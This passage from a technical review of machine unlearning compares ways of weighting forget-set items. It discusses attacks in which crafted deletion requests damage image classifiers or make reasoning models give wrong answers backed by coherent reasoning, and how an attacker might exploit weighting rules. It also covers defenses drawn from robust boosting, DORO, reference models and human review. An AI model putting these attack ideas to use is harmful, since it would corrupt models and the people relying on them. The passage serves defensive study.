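Li and colleagues also propose a defense that looks for threatened entities before unlearning and restores them afterward. On LLaMA, for targets drawn from general facts, it raised the target score after gradient ascent from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842. But the score for the entities that were supposed to be forgotten also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590. Their original score was 0.830, so the defense undid nearly half of the requested forgetting.

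Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add another risk. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) design unlearning requests that make a model produce a wrong answer with coherent reasoning to support it. They count an attack as successful only if it achieves both. Altered requests generally worked better than maliciously chosen but unaltered training examples, as they did for image classifiers.

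### What difficulty weighting would give an attacker

None of the attacks on image classifiers involved difficulty weighting, nor did the attack on certified unlearning. All of that harm occurs without it.

The closest thing to a comparison of weighted and unweighted unlearning is the proxy attack of Li and colleagues, which they ran with both gradient ascent and NPO, a method with a built-in saturation weight. For general facts and medical terms, NPO damaged the targets slightly more than gradient ascent did on both models, by 0.01 to 0.12 points. It also removed more of the requested entities each time, so the extra damage may reflect more forgetting.

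Weighting the examples would probably have changed little in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. They passed through the forget set once, in batches of 128 images, and no forget set had more than 100 images. Unlearning therefore took a single update, which left no later step for the weights to change. NPO's weights all start at 1, so its single update would match that of gradient ascent. Every image in the forget requests was also malicious, so LoReUn could only have shifted weight from one malicious image to another.

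Weighting can increase an attacker's share only when malicious and legitimate items are in the same batch. Suppose a legitimate item has p = 0.99 and a malicious one has p = 0.5, such as an image near the classifier's decision boundary. The table compares the initial gradient that gradient ascent applies to each item's label score.

| Weight | Push on the hostile item, as a multiple of the honest one |
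|---|---|
| Equal | 50 |
| p (LoReUn-d at temperature 1) | 25 |
| p⁵(1 − p) (SatImp) | 82 |
| 1 − p (importance only) | 2,500 |
| FaLW (class average 0.80, standard deviation 0.15, B = 1) | 1 |

SatImp gives very little weight to an item at p = 0.10, but it gives more weight to one at 0.5 than to one at 0.99 because its weight peaks at 0.83. (SatImp weights tokens, so its row applies to two tokens with these probabilities.) An attacker who can see the model's probabilities could therefore choose items that the rule weights heavily. A larger update doesn't always do more damage, since its direction also matters.

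If unlearning runs for many steps, an attacker could also try to exploit the feedback loop described earlier by requesting deletion of ordinary photographs that closely resemble the retain set. Their share of the weight could grow as the model forgot the honest requests. This is the one attack that matching requests to stored images would not catch, because the photographs are unaltered. Saturation weights could strengthen it, probably more with random relabeling than with gradient ascent. No published attack has tested this with either method.

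Attackers could also exploit other measures of difficulty. Someone who contributes training data could exploit a weight based on memorization by planting an unusual image with a wrong label. Under RapidUn's influence-based weights, a group of similar hostile items might raise one another's weights. An attacker with full access could choose items with any known weighting rule in mind. Capping the weights would limit how much an attacker gains from them, but the results of Huang and colleagues show that hostile items can do a lot of damage even at equal weight.

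## Weighting rules that limit the influence of faulty items

Long before anyone weighted a forget set, researchers limited the influence of bad examples in ordinary training by capping each example's weight, giving up on examples that stayed wrong for too long, discarding the most extreme examples before reweighting, and comparing each loss with a reference. All four methods could work in unlearning, but they would have to be adapted. A mislabeled example in ordinary training usually has a high loss, whereas faulty items in a forget set can have very high or very low losses. A clean photograph included by mistake tends to have one of the highest forget losses, while an item the model never learned tends to have one of the lowest.

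### Capping the weight of each item

Suppose a forget set has n items, a fraction e of them are faulty, and the weights add up to 1. Under equal weighting, each item has a weight of 1/n. If no item may have more than c times that, the en faulty items together have at most

$$en\cdot\frac{c}{n}=ce.$$

At a contamination rate of 5%, a cap of c = 2 limits the faulty items to 10% of the weight, and c = 10 limits them to 50%. A cap of 20 or more gives no protection. These limits hold however the rule measures difficulty, and even if an attacker chose the items.

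BalDRO-G keeps only the hardest half of the data, so each remaining item has a weight of 2/n, which is equivalent to a cap of 2. The faulty items' share of the weight can exceed the 10% limit in a single batch (two faulty items in a batch of 16 could make up a quarter of the eight that remain), but not on average over all batches.

A forget loss with a limited range also acts as a cap. With NPO's loss and T = 2, the range of BalDRO-DV's weights limits faulty items at a 5% contamination rate to 9.5% of the weight when β = 1, but only to 98% when β = 0.1. (This assumes that no item's probability rises above its original value.)

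#### SmoothBoost

*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) introduces SmoothBoost, a boosting algorithm that caps the weight of each example. Each example's raw weight starts at 1, never goes higher, and falls as the classifiers found so far get the example right by a growing margin. SmoothBoost divides the raw weights by their sum before training the next classifier, and stops once the average raw weight drops below a chosen level κ. Until then, no example can have more than 1/κ times an equal share of the total weight, which is 10 times when κ = 0.1.

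Capping the weights helps against malicious noise because it limits the corrupted examples' share of the total weight. Suppose the weak learner can always find a rule that is right on 70% of the clean weight, and the corrupted examples, with a share w of the total weight, contradict the rule every time. Boosting can still make progress while the rule's weighted error, 0.3(1 − w) + w, is below 0.5, which requires w to be below about 29%. In Dietterich's experiment, the corrupted examples reached about 50% of the total weight under AdaBoost. If no example can have more than c times the average weight, w stays below about 29% whenever the contamination rate is less than 0.29/c, or 2.9% for a cap of 10.

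Servedio used SmoothBoost to build noise-tolerant learning algorithms for linear classifiers. These algorithms tolerate a lower rate of malicious noise as the margin shrinks, because a smaller margin gives the weak learner a smaller advantage over guessing. This dependence on the margin makes the guarantee compatible with Long and Servedio's theorem.

*Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (Gavinsky, 2003) introduced the first booster that both caps the weights and adapts to each weak classifier's accuracy. Gavinsky applied it to agnostic learning, which does not assume that any classifier in the allowed family fits all the labels. He proved a lower limit on the error boosting can achieve in that setting, and his algorithm comes within a constant factor of it.

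#### A cap on weight is not a cap on the update

In the earlier example with 5 clean photographs among 100, weighting at T = 1 gave the clean ones 49% of the weight. A cap of 2 would cut that to 10%. Under random relabeling, however, the cap would reduce their share of the push on the old labels only from 94% to 67%, because relabeling pushes hardest on examples that the model still recognizes. With equal weights, their share of the push would be 49%.

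A developer could reduce the extra push that gradient ascent gives to never-learned items by limiting the length of each example's gradient, as developers already do in differentially private training (which limits how much any one example can affect a model). Capping weights does not reduce this extra push, which exists even when all weights are equal. With a gradient limit of 0.1, the push on an item at p = 0.10 would fall from 0.90 to 0.1, while the push on a memorized item at p = 0.99 would stay at 0.01, so the ratio between them would drop from 90 to 10.

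### Giving up on hopeless examples

A capped booster can keep an example at its maximum weight for the whole run. Yoav Freund, one of AdaBoost's inventors, designed a family of boosters that eventually stop trying. The first was boost-by-majority, which fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every classifier one vote. Cheamanunkul and colleagues give its potential as a recursion:

$$\Phi_i^{t}=\left(\tfrac12+\gamma\right)\Phi_{i+1}^{t+1}+\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right)\Phi_{i-1}^{t+1}.$$

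Here i is the example's current lead in votes, and the potential after the last round is 1 if the lead is negative and 0 otherwise. The potential is thus the chance that the example will be misclassified if each remaining classifier is right about it with probability ½ + γ. An example's weight reflects how much the next vote could change that chance. If an example is 12 votes behind with 10 rounds left, it will be misclassified whatever the remaining votes are, so its weight is zero.

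BrownBoost extends this idea to votes of different sizes. It replaces the round number with a clock t that runs from 0 to 1. If u = 1 − t is the time left, the potential at margin s is

$$\Phi(s,t)=\Pr\!\left[Z>\frac{s}{\sqrt{u}}+2\sqrt{\beta u}\right],$$

where Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution and β is a setting. The slope of this potential gives a weight proportional to

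$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s+2u\sqrt{\beta})^2}{2u}\right).$$

This weight follows a bell curve. With β = 1, it peaks at a margin of −1 halfway through the run. At that point, an example at −5 has about three ten-millionths of the weight of an example at 0, whereas AdaBoost would give it 148 times the weight of the example at 0. RobustBoost also uses a bell curve, but its center and width follow a different schedule.

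Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested both on their version of Long and Servedio's data. The table gives error rates measured against the true labels.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost, narrow margin | BrownBoost, narrow margin | RobustBoost, narrow margin | BrownBoost, wider margin | RobustBoost, wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 23% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
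| 30% | 24% | 9% | 12% | 4% | 3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, AdaBoost stopped improving after about 50 rounds because it put large weights on large-margin examples whose labels had been flipped. The other two methods had greatly reduced those weights after 100 rounds and went on to find a much better classifier.

The advantage was smaller on real data. On satellite images with 20% label noise and 1,126 training examples, the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, with a maximum of 1) was 0.946 for AdaBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With clean labels and four times as many examples, AdaBoost was slightly ahead, scoring 0.983 to BrownBoost's 0.977 and RobustBoost's 0.976. Cheamanunkul and colleagues say that both robust boosters beat LogitBoost in every setting, but LogitBoost scored higher than both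 in that last test, at 0.983.

Both methods need an error goal, which is a guess at the fraction of examples to give up on. Guessing too low hurts accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped and a goal of 8%, both had an error of 40% on the true training labels. With a goal of 12%, BrownBoost's error was 14% and RobustBoost's was 0%. For the tests in the table, Cheamanunkul and colleagues started the goal at zero and raised it slightly whenever boosting stalled, so they didn't have to know the noise rate.

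In unlearning, the counterpart of the margin would be how far an item's probability has fallen toward its target. A bell-shaped weight could then limit two kinds of faulty item. Never-learned items would get little weight because they start below the target. Clean photographs that stay at 0.9 after the valid ones have dropped to 0.05 would lose their weight late in the run, which would break the feedback loop. The timing matters because nearly every valid item starts close to p = 1, so a rule that gave such items little weight from the beginning would produce almost no forgetting.

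### Trimming before reweighting

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) examines why distributionally robust optimization (DRO) often performs poorly in practice. The paper uses DRO to protect the groups on which a classifier performs worst, without giving the algorithm group labels. One version of DRO, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Another, χ²-DRO, measures the distance from equal weights with a chi-squared formula.

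Their first test used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people who have been arrested will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Both versions were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times. Both versions became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049 examples. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

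The label-flipping test is better evidence that errors cause the problem than the test that removed 1,000 "outliers". Many of those outliers were probably correct records of people whose behavior was hard to predict, since even the best method in the study reached only about 70% accuracy on COMPAS.

#### How DORO works

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization. For each batch of n examples, it:

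1. computes the losses and sorts them;
2. drops the ⌊εn⌋ examples with the highest loss, where ε is a guess at the share of outliers;
3. applies DRO to the rest and updates the model.

In a batch of 100 with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the CVaR version drops the 5 examples with the highest loss and trains on the next 19. It repeats the selection at every step, so a dropped example can return later.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and CivilComments contains online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

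| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although several of the gains on the two larger data sets are within the margin of error. Average accuracy usually rose too, but for χ²-DRO on CelebA it fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy during training fell from 21.5 to 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings, and a developer who doesn't know the groups would not have those labels.

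Zhai and colleagues also prove a bound for the model that exactly minimizes the trimmed CVaR objective. Its CVaR on clean data is within a constant times σ√ε of the best possible, provided that the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ² and ε is at least the true share of outliers. They do not prove that their algorithm finds this model.

#### How the filter can fail

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows that DORO can fail even at estimating a mean. With α = 1 and squared distance as the loss, it repeatedly drops the points farthest from its current estimate and moves toward the average of the rest.

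Suppose 90% of the points in a 100-dimensional dataset come from a standard normal distribution, and the other 10% are outliers, all at the point (10, 0, …, 0). A typical clean point is also about 10 from the origin, but in a random direction, so the outliers don't stand out by distance.

The plain average of all the points is (1, 0, …, 0). The squared distance from there is 81 to each outlier and about 101 to a typical clean point, so the filter drops clean points and keeps every outlier. The next estimate is at least 1.1 in the first coordinate, farther from the true mean than the plain average was. Starting from the true mean doesn't help either, because the outliers' squared distance is then 100, about average for the clean points, and the filter again drops only clean points.

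The error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Better methods analyze the points together. In this example, the variance is about 9.9 along the first coordinate and 0.9 along the others, which indicates a problem in that direction. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas use this kind of filter in their algorithm and prove an error of order √ε that does not grow with the dimension. Their guarantee covers linear models with certain convex losses, so it does not extend to deep networks.

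Trimming by loss therefore works only if the bad examples have extreme losses. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) also proposes filtering out poorly fitting observations, in a Bayesian version of DRO. Any such filter depends on poor fit being a sign of error.

#### Trimming a forget set

Trimming by forget loss would remove the items to which the model still assigns the highest probability. In the example of 100 photographs, this would remove all five clean ones once the model had forgotten the valid ones. At the start, when every photograph has a probability near 1, it would remove whichever five happened to have the highest probabilities.

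Batch size is another obstacle to trimming. With ε = 0.05, trimming removes nothing from a batch of 16, because ⌊0.8⌋ is 0, and removes one item from a batch of 32. At 5% contamination, 48% of batches of 32 would contain at least two faulty items, so at least one would remain after trimming. Another 19% would contain none, so trimming would remove a valid request.

Trimming at the other end would target never-learned items, which have the lowest forget loss. Mistakes there would usually matter less, because the model already gives these items low probability. But a model that gives one wording low probability may still have the information, and it might reveal the same address in answer to a different question.

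### Two meanings of "noise"

Shao and colleagues describe DRO as making models "demonstrably more tolerant to noise and variability in training data", but Zhai and colleagues found that noise in the training data makes DRO worse. Both can be true if "noise" means something different in each case.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas distinguish the stages at which data can differ from what a developer wants. Some training examples may be wrong before training begins, which they call contamination. The training set is also only a sample, and the people or texts the model is later used on may differ from it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is designed for the later stages. If a medical model is trained mostly on data from adults and then used on more children, giving more weight to the worst-served patients can help. But if some of the records are false, the same rule may give those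 records more weight.

Shao and colleagues also point to research on preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers and a label saying which one people preferred. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, developed a method of this kind, called Dr. DPO, and tested it on data with some of the preferences swapped. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(h/\beta')\big],$$

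where h is the log-probability of the recorded preference and β′ is a setting. Each pair's weight is proportional to exp(h/β′). At β′ = 1, a pair whose recorded preference has a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one at 0.1.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits, so a swapped pair tends to lose weight. BalDRO-DV's weighting has the opposite sign and gives more weight to examples with high losses. Wu and colleagues report better results with Dr. DPO on noisy data, but those results are no reason to expect BalDRO to tolerate faulty forget items.

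Reversing the sign in unlearning would not solve the problem either. With gradient ascent, the weight would become a negative power of p. Clean photographs that stayed at 0.9 would get less weight than valid ones that had fallen to 0.05, but items the model had never learned would get far more. The weight would also grow without limit as an item's probability approached zero, making the collapse that NPO was designed to prevent more likely.

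### Comparing each item with a reference

A high training loss can mean that a model has not yet learned an example or that the example can't be learned. Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that Are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, separate the two with a second model trained on other data. They select examples by their reducible loss:

$$\ell_{\text{current model}}(x,y)-\ell_{\text{reference model}}(x,y).$$

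Suppose a mislabeled photograph has a loss of 4.0 under the current model and 3.9 under the reference model. Its reducible loss is only 0.1, so the method skips it. A correctly labeled photograph with losses of 2.0 and 0.2 has a reducible loss of 1.8 and gets priority, although its current loss is lower.

The unlearning version would reverse the subtraction. The reference would be a model that never trained on the item, and the score would be log(p/p_ref), the extra log-probability from training on it. The values in the table are made up but plausible.

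| Forget-set item | p, original model | p, reference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized home address, valid request | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Dog photograph whose wrong label the model learned | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Typical cat photograph, flagged by mistake | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Address the model never learned | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Another person's memorized address, included by mistake | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

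A weight based on this excess would handle the first four items well. It would target what the model memorized and leave alone both the typical cat and the never-learned address, which no rule based on p alone could do. The last row shows its limit, because the excess measures whether there is something to remove but not whether it should be removed.

The hard part is finding a reference model. A model retrained without the forget set would be ideal, but a developer who had one would not need unlearning. On TOFU, the language model as it was before training on the invented authors would work well. But if the forget set contains the lyrics of a famous song, almost any other language model was probably trained on them too.

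FaLW uses held-out images of the same class instead of a second model. This takes less compute but is less precise, because a typical photograph can score well above its class average without being memorized. Comparing each image with the most similar held-out images, rather than the whole class, might correct this.

### Tests in unlearning

Two of these approaches have direct counterparts with published unlearning results. BalDRO-G keeps the hardest half, and FaLW uses comparison with unseen data. The forget sets in both sets of experiments contained no deliberate errors, so the results show how much the rules help or hurt on valid requests, but not how well they protect against faulty ones. The original studies of SmoothBoost, BrownBoost, RobustBoost, DORO and reducible-loss selection all concern ordinary training.

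The results for BalDRO-G suggest that a cap can sacrifice some of the benefit of weighting. When Shao and colleagues removed 5% of TOFU, forget quality rose as follows:

| Base method | No added weighting | BalDRO-G | BalDRO-DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.965 |
| SimNPO | 0.466 | 0.713 | 0.866 |

BalDRO-G's gain was a quarter of BalDRO-DV's with NPO and about three fifths with SimNPO. However, the two rules differ in more than the cap. BalDRO-G leaves out half of each batch, and when BalDRO-DV is used with NPO's loss, it may have a low cap of its own, depending on β.

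With SatImp, BalDRO-G worked better than BalDRO-DV. On 1% of TOFU, a measure of how easily the forgotten text could be extracted fell from 0.204 to 0.161 with BalDRO-G but rose to 0.452 with BalDRO-DV.

FaLW's comparison with unseen images helped even when the forget set was balanced across classes. With 30% of CIFAR-100 as the forget set, Yu and colleagues found that FaLW's average gap to the retrained model was 0.68 points, compared with 1.55 for SalUn. FaLW almost matched the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, but SalUn was slightly closer on test accuracy.

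### The risk of skipping valid requests

A weighting rule based on loss can fail to distinguish a valid request from a faulty one. Suppose one person withdraws permission to use a photograph of their cat, and a software error adds a similar photograph to the same forget set. The model may assign both photographs' labels a probability of 0.99, and a reference model may assign both 0.98. The requests differ in who made them and why, which no loss measures.

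In ordinary training, dropping a few good examples does little harm because the model can learn the same thing from similar ones. But one deletion request can't stand in for another, so if a developer trims a request from the forget set, that deletion has not happened, however well the method works on the rest.

The robust methods are designed to give up some valid examples. DORO's guarantee requires a trimming rate at least as high as the true share of outliers, and Cheamanunkul and colleagues recommend an error goal slightly above the noise rate. Suppose a developer expects 5% of 10,000 requests to be faulty and trims that many, but the true rate is 1%. Even if the filter catches all 100 faulty requests, it also skips 400 valid ones.

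Trimming would often skip the requests that matter most, because text that appears many times in the training data tends to keep a high probability during unlearning and is also the text outsiders are most likely to be able to extract. An item could also stay trimmed permanently. In ordinary training, a trimmed example can return as the model learns from similar ones, but in unlearning it tends to keep its high probability while the others fall, so it will probably rank first again at the next step.

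A cap on an item's weight is less drastic, since it only slows the forgetting of a hard item. But if the developer compensates by training longer, the faulty items get more updates too. Adding a minimum weight would ensure that every item has some influence on training. If each weight had to stay between half and twice an equal share, and 5% of the items were faulty, those items would hold between 2.5% and 10% of the total weight. That limits the damage without abandoning any request, though a hard item might still not be forgotten by the end of training.

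#### Human review

A developer could use trimming to flag requests for a person to check, rather than to reject them automatically. The developer would unlearn the rest first and then, in a second run, unlearn the flagged requests that the reviewer confirms.

The review workload would be manageable in many cases. In the example above, 500 of the 10,000 requests would go to review, and reviewers would return the 400 valid ones to the queue. The delay still matters, because the GDPR normally allows one month to respond to a request. An output filter could block the disputed material in the meantime, though it would not remove anything from the model.

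Reviewers are best at catching mistakes in the request itself, such as a clean photograph that a filter flagged or a document about the wrong person. They can't tell by looking at an item whether the model ever learned it or whether an attacker has altered a few pixels. They also never see the faulty items that the trimming rule misses, which would include outliers like those in the mean-estimation example.

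#### Checks against the retain set

A developer could also test how forgetting an item would affect the model's performance on the retain set. The simplest check compares the item's gradient with the gradients of similar retain examples. A stronger check unlearns the item on a copy of the model and measures the loss on those examples before and after. Both take much less compute if the developer runs them only on items that the weighting rule has singled out.

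This test could catch crafted images like those of Huang and colleagues, which severely damage the model's performance on the retain set when unlearned. It could also flag never-learned items, whose gradients overlapped heavily with the retain gradient in Kim and colleagues' experiments. For a flagged cat photograph, the test would show that unlearning it harms the model's performance on other cat images.

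However, the withdrawn cat photograph would also fail the check against the retain set. That check measures how much a deletion would damage the model, and a person's right to have their data removed doesn't normally depend on that damage. A failed check is therefore a reason to use a gentler method, or to leave the item out of the next full retraining, but not to refuse the request. For typical photographs, a very gentle method may be enough, since a model retrained without them would still recognize them. A valid item that the model has memorized and that overlaps with the retain set remains difficult, because removing it quickly damages the model and leaving it in place breaks the promise to delete it.
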